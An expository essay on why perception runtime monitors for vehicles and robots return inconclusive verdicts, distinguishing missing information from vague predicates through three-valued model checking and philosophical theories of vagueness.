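# Unknown and borderline: two reasons why a perception monitor's verdict can be inconclusive

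## What does it mean when a perception monitor answers "inconclusive"?

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports whether a stated requirement holds. Engineers use runtime monitors on cars, drones and robot arms, where checking every possible behaviour before deployment would be impractical. A perception monitor is a runtime monitor for a requirement about things the system must recognise through cameras or other sensors, for example that no person is near the vehicle. The monitor's report at a given moment is its verdict, usually "true" or "false". Many monitors can also return a third verdict, such as "unknown", "uncertain" or a question mark. Any verdict that is neither true nor false is called "inconclusive", whatever its cause.

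Two invented scenes show how different the causes can be. Suppose a monitor checks the requirement that no pedestrian is within two metres of a car while it is moving. In the first scene, the car creeps past a parked truck that hides a stretch of kerb less than two metres away, where someone may be standing. In the second, the only person on the street is a metre and a half from the moving car, in full view and good light, with one foot on a kick scooter and the other on the ground. It is unclear whether this person counts as a pedestrian. A cautious monitor returns "inconclusive" in both scenes. Looking behind the truck would resolve the first case, but looking longer at the person with the scooter would not help with the second.

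### From the sensor to the verdict

Monitors of this kind start from a written specification. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) describes how engineers first state the properties that go with unsafe states, usually in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". They then compile these formulas into an observer, which signals another part of the system to intervene when the specified condition holds. The smallest parts of a formula are atomic predicates, which are basic yes-or-no descriptions. The car's requirement is that two of these, "a pedestrian is within two metres" and "the vehicle is moving", are never true together.

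To evaluate the predicate about movement, the monitor only has to compare the speed from a wheel sensor with zero, but no sensor delivers a number for "pedestrian". Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* that even "the robot is near the obstacle" requires an additional classifier or detector, or a hand-built feature extractor, and that each such module can introduce errors. A trained network therefore first turns the raw sensor data into a label or a number, which the monitor uses to determine the truth values of the atomic predicates and then evaluate the formula.

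Instead of a task-specific classifier, their own system uses an encoder, a network that turns each camera image into a vector, and measures how far that vector lies from the vectors of reference images. In their worked example, the predicate "object not grasped" holds as long as the distance is at most 0.409. Four successive frames give distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The predicate holds in the first three frames and fails in the fourth, so the requirement that it always hold also fails. The margin was 0.082 in the first frame and only 0.006 in the third, but the predicate counts as true in both.

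Nothing in this pipeline produces an inconclusive verdict by itself. A detector that lists the objects it finds will list nobody behind the truck, and a monitor that treats everyone missing from the list as missing from the street will report no problem. Logicians call treating unlisted facts as false the closed-world assumption. Ciucci, Dubois and Lawry (2014), in *Borderline vs. unknown*, contrast it with the open-world assumption, under which an unlisted fact may be true or false. Similarly, a classifier that has to pick one class per object will pick one for the person with the scooter.

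Definite labels can also change from one moment to the next. In an early example, from *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ran a detection network of the time over six frames of street video. The network labelled one road user a cyclist in the first two frames and a pedestrian in the third. In their logic, one can require that a new object receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. They had in mind the 2018 accident in Tempe involving an Uber vehicle. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system never settled on a single class and so could not predict the person's path.

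A monitor can give an inconclusive verdict only if someone designs that option into it. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define the verdicts by what the observer knows. The verdict is "true" if the observer knows that the requirement holds, "false" if the observer knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise. Here, the observer knows something if it is the case in every course of events compatible with the observations so far. If the car's camera images are compatible with there being a person behind the truck and with there being no one, the verdict is "?". The verdict is also "?" when the outcome depends on events that have not yet happened.

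Monitors with learned components reach a similar result statistically. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train a network to estimate quantities such as the clearance in front of a vehicle from images. They then subtract a margin set from the network's errors on held-out data. The monitor marks a time step SAFE if the reduced estimate still satisfies the requirement, and UNCERTAIN otherwise. They tested two versions on overhead images rendered from Waymo's driving recordings. One requirement was that the front clearance had been sufficient throughout the preceding 1.6 seconds. It held at every time step, but one version marked 14.5% of the steps UNCERTAIN and the other marked 25.6%.

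Inconclusive verdicts were even more frequent in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The monitor checks a simulated street scene with the car's planned path drawn in, and its verdict is a set that may contain SAFE, UNSAFE or both. Over 15,321 test frames, both labels appeared in 37.6% of cases with one underlying model and in 33.6% with another. That record looks better when compared with the same models forced to give a single answer, which flagged only 4.6% and 39.1% of the frames in which the planned path led to a collision. The set-valued monitor flagged 89.6% and 88.4% of those frames, but it also raised false alarms on roughly half of the safe ones.

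In both experiments, the designers had defined precise yes-or-no questions beforehand, namely whether the clearance reaches a set value and whether the simulated car hits something within 2.5 seconds. Every inconclusive verdict came from a lack of information, whether the cause was a hidden road user, a poor estimate or uncertainty about what a pedestrian would do next. The person with the scooter presents a difficulty that neither experiment included.

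### Unknown and borderline

An inconclusive verdict is *unknown* if the monitor lacks information about the world, the future or the system that would settle the case. A case is *borderline* if the ordinary meaning of the predicate does not settle it even when every relevant measurement is known. Ciucci and colleagues, who work on the logic of imperfect information, put the two side by side in a table of four people and two predicates:

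| Name | Tall | Single |
|---|---|---|
| John | true | true |
| Paul | borderline | true |
| George | false | unknown |
| Ringo | false | false |

George is either single or not, and the table doesn't record which, but someone could find out by asking him. The table isn't missing any fact about Paul. His height has been measured, but it falls in the range where "tall" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Ciucci and colleagues describe Paul's entry as complete knowledge in terms that allow a middle value, and George's as incomplete knowledge in terms that allow only yes or no. They place the middle range between 1.70 and 1.80 metres in one passage and between 1.6 and 1.8 in another, and they concede that any such interval is probably too precise.

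Everyday speech uses "borderline" more loosely, and philosophers distinguish relative from absolute borderline cases. *Vagueness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. People cannot tell by looking at him. His mother could calculate his body mass index and then check a chart of weight for height, but each method leaves some cases undecided. The boy is borderline only relative to the methods tried so far if some other possible method could settle the question, and he is an absolute borderline case if none could. For a monitor, the relative cases are unknown and only the absolute ones are borderline. The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in a 1902 dictionary entry separated uncertainty due to an interpreter's ignorance from uncertainty that arises because "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate".

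As a working test, an inconclusive verdict counts as unknown if perfect measurements of everything relevant, including what has yet to happen, would settle the case. If they would not, the case is borderline.

With perfect measurement, we could see the kerb behind the truck and know whether someone on foot is standing there. The person in full view is halfway onto a scooter. Even if we knew the weight on each foot to the gram, the scooter's speed and the route of the whole trip, we still couldn't determine whether that person is a pedestrian. If the hidden person turned out to have a scooter too, the same question would arise for them.

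Some evidence that the word leaves room here comes from organisations that must write down what counts as a pedestrian, because they pay people to label images. They have dealt with scooters in quite different ways:

- The driving dataset *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot and puts electric scooters in a separate class of small personal vehicles.
- The labelling rules of the data company Scale AI have a class called "wheeled pedestrian" for people on non-motorised scooters. The same rules also mention pedestrians on scooters under "pedestrian with object", while asking labellers to keep the two classes apart.
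- In the driving dataset *nuScenes* (2020), adults, children and police officers all fall under the detection class "pedestrian", but "personal mobility" belongs to no detection class at all.
- For surveillance video, Kitware's *MEVA Annotation Definitions* give a foot-powered scooter as an example of a "bicycle" and track it separately from its user.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The rules serve different purposes, and some cover electric scooters while others cover foot-powered ones, so they do not all contradict one another. It still matters that none of these passages addresses a person with one foot on the ground. *Mixed Signals* comes closest with "on foot", but that phrase does not clearly cover the person in the scene, who has only one foot on the ground.

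The test is limited because it is a thought experiment, and people can misjudge which measurements are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Anyone who had called it borderline would have stopped looking too soon. The line between clear and borderline cases can also be unclear, as it is for when twilight begins. It therefore seems sensible to treat "borderline" as a provisional finding.

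The test also does not determine whether a borderline case has a correct answer that nobody can know. Theories of vagueness disagree about whether "pedestrian" has an exact boundary that nobody can locate or no exact boundary at all. The test detects only that the measurements fail to settle the case, which is true on either view.

### Combining inconclusive parts

A monitor rarely stops at one atomic predicate. It needs rules for what to do when one part of a formula is inconclusive and another is not, and the most common choice is the strong Kleene tables, named after the logician Stephen Kleene. They compute the value of a compound from the values of its parts alone. If one writes 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for the third value, the rules are short: "not" turns a value v into 1 − v, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Not" thus swaps true and false and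 leaves ½ as it is. For "and" and "or", where the order of the parts makes no difference, the results are:

| One part | Other part | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries follow everyday reasoning. One false part makes an "and" false, and one true part makes an "or" true, whatever the other part is.

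For the car beside the truck, let P stand for "a pedestrian is within two metres" and M for "the vehicle is moving". The requirement at each moment is "not (P and M)". The kerb is hidden, so P has the value ½. While the car moves, M is 1, and "P and M" takes the smaller value, ½. Negating ½ gives ½, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the car stops, M becomes 0, so "P and M" is 0 and the requirement is true, whether or not a pedestrian is behind the truck. Writing the requirement as "not P, or not M" gives the same verdicts, because "or" takes the larger value, which is ½ for the moving car and 1 for the stationary one.

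P is also ½ for the person with the scooter, and the calculation and verdict are the same as for the truck.

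## How does checking an incomplete model produce the answer "unknown"?

When the kerb is hidden, the value ½ means that a fact exists but the monitor lacks it. Model checking, a way of examining a system before it runs, provides a detailed theory of such gaps. An engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them, and writes the requirement as a temporal formula. A program called a model checker then works out whether every behaviour the model allows, including those that never end, satisfies the formula. A runtime monitor, by contrast, follows a single behaviour as it unfolds.

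Ordinary model checking needs a complete model, and engineers often do not have one. Bruns and Godefroid, in *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (1999), started from systems with too many states for any tool to explore. They also mention systems with variables that are unreadable at some points during a run, which is similar to a car with a blocked view. Cerrito, Goranko and Paillocher, in *Partial Model Checking and Partial Model Synthesis in LTL* (2023), add a third case, unfinished designs.

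### Models with gaps

The standard kind of model is a Kripke structure, which consists of a set of states, a transition relation that specifies which states can follow which, and a labelling that makes each atomic proposition true or false in each state. Every state has at least one successor, so a stopped system repeats its last state for ever. The *partial Kripke structures* of Bruns and Godefroid differ only in the labelling, which may also label a proposition "unknown" in some states.

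Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi (2018), in *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design*, use a half-designed vacuum-cleaner robot as their example. Its states are OFF, IDLE, MOVING and CLEANING. Its propositions record whether the robot is on, is moving, is sucking up dust and has reached the site it should clean. In IDLE the robot is on, stands still and does not suck, but the designer has left open whether it has reached the site. She has also left open whether it sucks while in MOVING. Three of her requirements get three different answers:

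- "The robot must be on before it can move" is true, whatever she decides about the open entries.
- "If the robot is on and standing still, it must be sucking" is false, because IDLE already violates it.
- "The robot sucks only if it has reached the site" is unknown. A run that goes from OFF through IDLE and then stays in MOVING for ever would violate it if the robot sucks on the way. If she decides that it does not, the requirement holds.

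The same device covers the parts of a large system that a tool has not explored. Bruns and Godefroid add one state in which every proposition is unknown and whose only transition leads back to itself. They direct every unexplored transition to this state.

### Why a definite answer lasts

A partial model is useful only if its definite answers also hold of the real system. To show that they do, Bruns and Godefroid order truth values by how much information they carry. "Unknown" lies below "true" and below "false", and neither of those two lies below the other. They then extend the ordering to states. A state t is at least as complete as a state s if three conditions hold:

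1. Each proposition is either unknown in s or has the same value in s and t.
2. For every transition from s there is one from t, and the state it leads to is again at least as complete.
3. For every transition from t there is one from s that corresponds to it in the same way.

A *completion* of a partial model is a structure that is at least as complete as the partial model and has no unknown entries. Several states of a completion may correspond to a single state of the partial model, so one extra state can represent everything unexplored.

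Bruns and Godefroid's theorem is that t is at least as complete as s exactly when every formula has at least as informative a value in t as in s. A formula that is true or false on the partial model therefore keeps that value in every completion. This is because the strong Kleene tables give a compound a definite value only when its definite parts already determine it, so filling in the remaining parts cannot change the result. The temporal operators amount to long "ands" and "ors" over later states, so the guarantee extends from atomic propositions to whole formulas.

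When a three-valued model is refined, only the answer "unknown" can change. With only two truth values, refinement can also change a true or false answer. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, consider a counter that goes up or down by one at each step, and simplified models that lump several of its states together. In a coarse model, some sequence of three steps brings the counter to zero. A finer model of the same counter has no such sequence, so the first answer was only a result of lumping states together.

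### Evaluating a formula from its parts

Bruns and Godefroid's 1999 method computes the value of a formula from the values of its parts, and later authors call it the *compositional* semantics. The model checker looks up the value of each atomic proposition in the labelling and applies the Kleene tables to "not", "and" and "or". For "in every next state", it takes the smallest value of the subformula among the successors. Along a single path, "always" takes the smallest value the subformula has at any moment, and "eventually" takes the largest.

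"f until g" takes a little more work. It requires that g holds at some moment and that f holds at every moment before that. For each candidate moment, the checker takes the smallest value among g at that moment and f at all earlier ones. It then takes the largest of these results. Bruns and Godefroid give the following values for the first three states of a path:

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
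|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| g | ½ | 0 | 1 |

State 0 contributes ½, because g is unknown and no earlier state exists where f must hold. State 1 contributes 0, because g is false. State 2 contributes 1, because g is true and f was true in both earlier states. The largest of these values is 1, so "f until g" is true even though g was unknown in state 0. A checker that stopped at the first unknown value would not have reached this result.

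Bruns and Godefroid show in *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) that two ordinary two-valued checks are enough, so existing tools can do the whole computation. The pessimistic check treats every unknown entry as false, and the optimistic check treats every unknown entry as true. If the formula holds even under the pessimistic check, the answer is "true". If it fails even under the optimistic check, the answer is "false". Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

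Treating an unknown p as false is the optimistic choice when the formula contains "not p", so the procedure first moves every "not" inward until it stands directly in front of an atomic proposition. It then replaces "not p" with a new proposition, p̄, which has the opposite label to p and is unknown wherever p is unknown. Where p is unknown, the pessimistic check makes both p and p̄ false, and the optimistic check makes both true. These steps take time proportional to the size of the model and the formula, so three-valued checking is in the same complexity class as ordinary checking.

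Where p is unknown, neither reading matches a real system, because exactly one of p and "not p" is true in a real system. Ignoring this connection is one reason the method takes little computation, but it also makes the method less precise.

### Checking every completion

The smallest example is a model with a single state, which loops back to itself and in which p is unknown. The compositional value of "p or not p" is the larger of ½ and 1 − ½, which is ½. But every completion makes p either true or false, and the formula is true either way. Bruns and Godefroid point out that the problem also affects formulas that are not tautologies. For example, "q and (p or not p)" is false when q is false. If q is true in the same state, the formula is true in every completion but still evaluates to unknown.

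Their remedy is the *thorough* semantics, which defines the value of a formula by looking at completions directly:

- The formula is true if every completion satisfies it.
- It is false if no completion satisfies it.
- It is unknown if some completions satisfy it and others do not.

A definite compositional answer is always correct by this standard, so the thorough semantics can only turn some of the unknowns into definite answers.

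Under the compositional method, the verdict can depend on how the requirement is worded. Suppose a rule demands that either a pedestrian is near and the car is slow, or no pedestrian is near and the car is slow. The car is slow, but the kerb is hidden, so both halves have the value ½, and so does the whole rule. Yet the rule is equivalent to "the car is slow", and in that wording it is true. Sebastiani (2025), in *Entailment vs. Verification for Partial-assignment Satisfiability and Enumeration*, finds the same difference in tools that search for solutions to logical formulas. Some researchers say that a partial assignment of truth values satisfies a formula if plugging in the values turns it into "true", and others say so if every way of extending the assignment satisfies it. Only the second definition always gives equivalent formulas the same answer. Sebastiani recommends it as the official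 meaning, with the first as a quick sufficient test.

A temporal example comes from Godefroid and Piterman (2009), in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*. A short program sets x to 1 and y to 0. It then sets x to 2·f(x) and y to f(y), where f is some function on whole numbers that the checker has not examined. Finally it sets x back to 1 and y back to 0. The requirement is that y is odd at some moment, and that at every moment x is odd or y is not odd. The model records only whether each number is odd:

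| Moment | x is odd | y is odd | x is odd or y is not odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After f | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| From then on | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the second step, x is even because the program has doubled a whole number, and y could be even or odd. The first half of the requirement has the value ½, the largest entry in the column for y. The second half also has the value ½, the smallest entry in the last column. The compositional answer is therefore "unknown".

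The thorough answer is "false". y could be odd only at the moment after f. If y is odd at that moment, x is even, so the second half of the requirement fails. If y is even, it is never odd, so the first half fails. The requirement therefore fails whatever f does. The compositional method misses this because it evaluates the two halves separately, which allows y to be odd for the first and even for the second.

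### What the extra precision costs

To find the thorough value, a checker has to determine whether some completion satisfies the formula and whether some completion violates it. Bruns and Godefroid call the first problem *generalized model checking*. It is ordinary model checking when the model has no unknown entries, and the satisfiability problem (whether any model makes the formula true) when every entry is unknown, so it is at least as hard as either.

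Trying completions one by one quickly becomes impractical. Even if completions can only fill in labels, 30 open entries allow 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Cleverer algorithms exist, but they cannot remove the worst case. *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, Godefroid's overview for a 2013 summer school, lists how the difficulty grows with the length of the formula for several logics. These include propositional logic, which has no temporal operators; computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas can describe some or all paths from a state; and linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single paths.

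| Logic | Compositional check | Generalized model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional | linear time | NP-complete |
| CTL | linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its complexity class. No known algorithm solves NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems need doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

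The 2000 paper wrongly put the LTL entry at EXPTIME. Godefroid and Piterman traced the mistake to an automaton in the proof that could not keep track of several different continuations at once. They also showed that the difficulty arises because a completion may give an open proposition one value on the first visit to a state and another on the second, depending on what has happened in between. Finding a suitable completion can therefore be as hard as designing a strategy that reacts correctly to every possible sequence of inputs.

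The problem is easier under two other definitions of completion. Godefroid and Piterman considered a weaker ordering that compares only individual paths, which makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it needs exponential memory. Cerrito and colleagues also study completions that keep the states and transitions fixed and only fill in the labels, giving each open entry a single permanent value. Deciding whether some such completion satisfies an LTL formula on all paths is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking.

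The worst cases are also less of a problem than the table suggests, because formulas are usually short and models large, and generalized model checking takes only polynomial time in the size of the model. For LTL safety requirements, whose violations can always be detected within finitely many steps, that time is linear.

Many requirements do not need the thorough check. Godefroid and Huth (2005), in *Model Checking Vs. Generalized Model Checking*, show that many temporal formulas of practical interest are "self-minimizing", which means that the compositional answer is already as precise as the thorough one. One sufficient condition, easy to check by eye, is that no atomic proposition occurs both with and without a "not" after all negations have been moved inward.

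The car's requirement passes this test because, in the form "not P, or not M", both of its propositions occur only with a "not". So when the compositional method returns "unknown" for the car beside the truck, a more thorough evaluation would also return "unknown".

Nejati, Gheorghiu and Chechik propose rewriting formulas that fail the test in *Thorough Checking Revisited* (2006). Their example is "y is always odd, and x is odd until y is not odd". The second half requires y to be not odd at some point, which the first half forbids. Compositional checking returns "maybe" for this formula on their model. Their algorithm turns the formula into one that requires x and y to be odd until something impossible happens, and the same compositional method then returns "false". However, a rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original.

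### Refining the model

Software model checkers often create the gaps in a model themselves. In predicate abstraction, a tool describes a program only by a few predicates, such as "x is odd", and treats all program states that agree on them as a single abstract state. In the three-valued version, a proposition is true in an abstract state if it is true in all the program states it represents, false if it is false in all of them, and unknown otherwise. When a check on this model returns "unknown", the tool can refine the abstraction by adding predicates, which splits the abstract states into smaller groups, and check again.

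This loop can take a lot of computation because each new predicate may double the size of the model, and Godefroid and Piterman note that the loop may never end. Godefroid therefore describes a procedure that starts with the compositional check, which takes little computation, moves on to generalized model checking if the answer is "unknown", and refines the abstraction only if the answer is still "unknown".

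For the program with 2·f(x), the second stage gives a definite answer. Godefroid contrasts it with a program that sets x to 1 and then to f(x), where the requirement is that x is always odd. That requirement is unknown under both semantics, because some functions return an odd number for 1 and others do not. To reach a definite answer, the tool needs more information about f.

The two programs show that the answer "unknown" has two different causes. In the second program, the model lacks a fact that only more information about f can supply. In the first program, the model already contains enough to reject the requirement, but the compositional method is too weak to detect this. "Unknown" is a misleading name in this case, because no missing fact could change the outcome, and more computation on the same model is enough to reach it. A finer abstraction that fixes whether y is odd also lets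 the compositional method give the right answer, but it requires gathering a fact that doesn't affect the outcome.

In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish a partly conclusive model from a partly conclusive verification procedure. These are two of their three reasons for using more than two truth values. Their example of such a procedure is bounded model checking, which examines behaviours only up to a fixed length, even when the model is complete.

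Their remaining reason is that truth may have more values than yes and no. Measurements might show that an area is polluted "highly", "much", "little" or "not at all", and each of these can serve as a truth value. The theory of partial models excludes this possibility by assuming that every open proposition has a definite value in the finished system. By definition, a completion must therefore make each proposition true or false in every state.

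The assumption is reasonable for the parity of a number, a design decision still to come and a person behind a truck, because somebody could in principle look at the finished system and see which completion was right. But for the person with one foot on the scooter, the completion that makes "pedestrian" true and the one that makes it false would match on every measurement, so looking could not show which was right.

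## Is a borderline case a hidden fact or no fact at all?

No measurement can show whether the person with one foot on the scooter is a pedestrian. Either "pedestrian" has an exact boundary that nobody can find, or it has no exact boundary. Peirce took the second view in a 1902 definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Whoever wrote the rule about pedestrians within two metres may never have thought of someone with a foot on a scooter. On Peirce's account, the writer's habits of speech don't determine whether they would have counted that person as a pedestrian.

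The philosopher Roy Sorensen divided borderline cases into relative ones, which some further method could settle, and absolute ones, which no method could. If a weight chart doesn't show whether a boy is obese, but a better test that allowed for muscle and bone would, he is only a relative case. New kinds of evidence sometimes become available. Some murder inquiries used to stall because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints.

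Sorensen believes that even an absolute borderline case has a right answer. He and Peirce could agree on which cases resist inquiry and still disagree about why.

### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

Philosophers call Sorensen's position epistemicism, because it treats vagueness as a limit on knowledge. Its other main defender is Timothy Williamson. In *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, Williamson (1996) says that statements that use vague terms are true or false, but that in borderline cases people cannot know which. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, reports that very few philosophers accept the theory. The arguments for it are harder to dismiss than that suggests.

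The sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about heaps of grain, works equally well for childhood. A one-day-old person is a child. If a person is a child at n days old, they are also a child at n + 1 days old. It follows that a person is still a child at 36,500 days old, or almost 100 years. That is false, so one of the premises must be false, and the second is the obvious candidate. But in classical logic, denying it implies that for some number n, a person is a child at n days old and no longer a child the day after. Epistemicists accept this consequence.

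Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, sets out another argument, which he takes from Williamson. It rests on a principle about truth that few people would question: "P" is true if and only if P. Suppose someone points at a patch of borderline red and maintains that neither "That is red" nor "That is not red" is true. The principle then leads to a contradiction:

1. "That is red" is not true, so that is not red.
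2. "That is not red" is not true, so it is not the case that that is not red.

If "That is red" were neither true nor false, the patch would have to be both not red and not not red. So anyone who accepts the principle and keeps classical logic has to say that the sentence is true or false, even though nobody can tell which.

Williamson explains why nobody can tell by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. If someone knows that a person n days old is a child, a person n + 1 days old must be a child too, since otherwise the judgement would be right only by luck. Suppose that childhood ends after day 5,000. Someone exactly 5,000 days old is then a child, but nobody can know it, because the same judgement would be false of someone a day older. A birth certificate doesn't help, since the person's age was never in doubt. The boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word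 "child", and Williamson thinks its position is as unpredictable as the weather far ahead.

Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, adds that this explanation predicts higher-order vagueness, which is unclarity about where the borderline cases begin. If knowing that somebody is a child requires a margin, knowing that one knows it requires a further margin. Some people will therefore know that a case is clear without being able to know that they know. Sorensen explains the ignorance differently. He holds that a borderline statement is true or false although nothing in the world makes it so, and Lanius reports that, for Sorensen, not even God could know which.

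Many critics grant that sharp boundaries are logically possible but think it extremely unlikely that rough everyday usage picks one out. Epistemicists reply that a word can have a sharp boundary without speakers choosing it. The environment may make some boundaries better candidates than others, and Williamson adds that a statement is false by default if nothing makes it true. The appeal to the environment seems more plausible for "gold" than for "child", since there is no obvious natural reason for childhood to end on one day rather than the next. For words like "child", epistemicists therefore have to rely mainly on Williamson's default rule.

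Another objection concerns attitudes weaker than knowledge. People who don't know whether there is life on other planets can still guess, hope or worry about it. But the philosopher Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. If he is right, vagueness differs from ordinary ignorance. Epistemicists reply by imagining an old man who bet, for each day of his life, that he did not become old on that day. He is old now, so he must have lost one of the bets, and he should have given each day some small probability of being the day he became old. This reply assumes that he became old on a particular day, which is what Field disputes.

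Wright thinks the defences of epistemicism are resourceful but "merely tours de force", and urges philosophers to keep looking for a coherent account in which borderline cases really are indeterminate.

### A word with part of its meaning missing

The classic account of that kind is supervaluationism. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates it with invented words. In one example, a whole number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. Nobody can discover whether 14 is nice, because the definition does not cover it.

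Fine contrasts this word with one that applies to exactly the numbers greater than 15. He allows that it might be undecidable whether infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two) fall under the second word, but he insists that the question is not vague. The difficulty would lie in the mathematics, since the word is precise. For the first word, a linguistic decision is enough to fill the gap. Adding that 14 is nice extends the word's meaning without changing anything already settled.

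A precisification is an admissible way of making a vague word fully precise. For Fine, a sentence is true if it is true on every precisification ("supertrue") and false if it is false on every one. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness* (2011), give a simplified example in which "tall" has only three precisifications, with cut-offs at 177, 180 and 182 centimetres. A man of 185 centimetres is tall on all three, so "he is tall" is true. A man of 170 centimetres is tall on none, so the sentence is false. A man of 179 centimetres is tall only on the first, so the sentence is neither true nor false. Alxatib and Pelletier compare epistemicism to picking one precisification and declaring it correct.

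Supervaluationists can use this example to answer the argument about the red patch. "He is tall" is not true of the man of 179 centimetres, because it fails on two precisifications. "He is not tall" isn't true of him either, because it fails on the first. The step from "'He is tall' is not true" to "he is not tall" is therefore invalid. Alxatib and Pelletier make this point against a closely related argument. One may infer "'P' is true" from P, and P from "'P' is true", but one may not infer "not P" from "'P' is not true".

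Williamson objects that this reply has awkward consequences. Supervaluationists accept "he is tall or he is not tall" because every precisification makes it true. If the principle about truth held without restriction, one half of that sentence would have to be true and the gap would disappear. To keep the gap, they must restrict several standard rules of proof, including proof by contradiction. They must also say that childhood has a last day, since it has one on every precisification, while denying that any particular day is definitely the last. Critics find this evasive, but supervaluationists think it explains why the paradox is puzzling. On their view, the claim that there is a boundary is true, but nobody can name one because its position varies between precisifications.

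Other gap theories put a region without truth values between the true and the false. They have a problem with boundaries, because they replace one sharp line with two, one at each end of the gap. Supervaluationists face the same problem, since the set of admissible precisifications seems to have a sharp edge. One reply is that "admissible" is vague too. Where the average height is about 180 centimetres, a cut-off of 200 for "tall" is inadmissible, but some cut-off between 180 and 200 may be neither admissible nor inadmissible. The same question then arises about the edges of "admissible", and the reply has to be repeated at every level.

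Degree theorists give statements any truth value from 0 to 1, so "he is tall" gradually becomes truer as height increases. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected that this replaces one artificial line with infinitely many, and that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A defender can answer that a polygon does become a better model of a circle as it gains sides. The theory also has trouble with hedged statements. We can confidently say that a man on the border between tall and average is "tall or of average height". But the usual rule gives an "or" statement the value of its truer half, so this one is only as true as the truer of two claims that nobody would assert alone.

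Another option is to leave open whether every statement is true or false, as intuitionists do. Their weaker logic lets them reject the second premise of the paradox without concluding that a sharp boundary exists. Fine has moved away from supervaluationism. In 2020 he challenged the possibility of a single borderline case, arguing that indeterminacy always belongs to a range of cases.

### Does anyone have to call a case borderline?

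Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists all assume that some cases are borderline, but Wright concludes in a 2021 book that there are no definite borderline cases. Diana Raffman offers some experimental support for a similar doubt. A minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange without seeming to misuse either word. If they are using both words correctly, calling a shade borderline is always optional.

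Defenders of the usual view argue that a pupil who uses "noonish" but recognises no borderline cases of it has not mastered the ending "-ish". They also compare vagueness with spelling. A professor who writes "judgment" loses no confidence on learning that "judgement" is also correct. But if he calls Martha a woman and then learns that she is young enough to be a borderline case, he switches to a more guarded description. He treats the news like evidence, which would be odd if he had only learned of another permissible way of speaking.

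These replies show that a competent speaker must recognise some borderline cases of a vague word, and that learning that a case is borderline should lower confidence. But they don't show that the speaker must classify any particular case as borderline. If one labeller confidently calls the person with the scooter a pedestrian and another confidently disagrees, both may be using the word correctly, and neither has measured anything that the other hasn't.

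### What exact measurement leaves open

An epistemicist calls a borderline case a kind of ignorance, which seems to put it together with the person behind the truck. But the ignorance is of a different fact. Suppose that "tall" has a hidden cut-off and that a man is about 179 centimetres tall. A better instrument can give his height to a tenth of a millimetre. Nobody will know whether he is tall even then, because the missing fact is the position of the cut-off. If Fine is right, the better instrument is just as useless, because there is no single cut-off. Whether there is a fact and whether measurement can settle the case are therefore separate questions:

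| Case | Is there a fact? | Can measurement settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| A person may be behind the truck | yes | yes |
| A man is of borderline height, and epistemicism is true | yes | no |
| A man is of borderline height, and supervaluationism is true | no | no |

An engineer deciding whether to add a camera needs only the last column, and the two theories agree on it.

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, uses a similar contrast to argue against epistemicism. People don't want to say yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". They are also reluctant to answer when asked whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is because they don't know. Dorr finds it natural to say that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to answer the question about the glass. An epistemicist will reply that such a person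 does not know all the facts, since where "pretty full" begins is one of them. The example does not settle that dispute, but both sides can accept that measuring the water more precisely would not help answer the question about the glass.

Lanius concludes that even an epistemicist should not equate vagueness with ignorance, because "ignorance" usually implies something one could come to know. Epistemicists hold that nobody could know the answer in an absolute borderline case.

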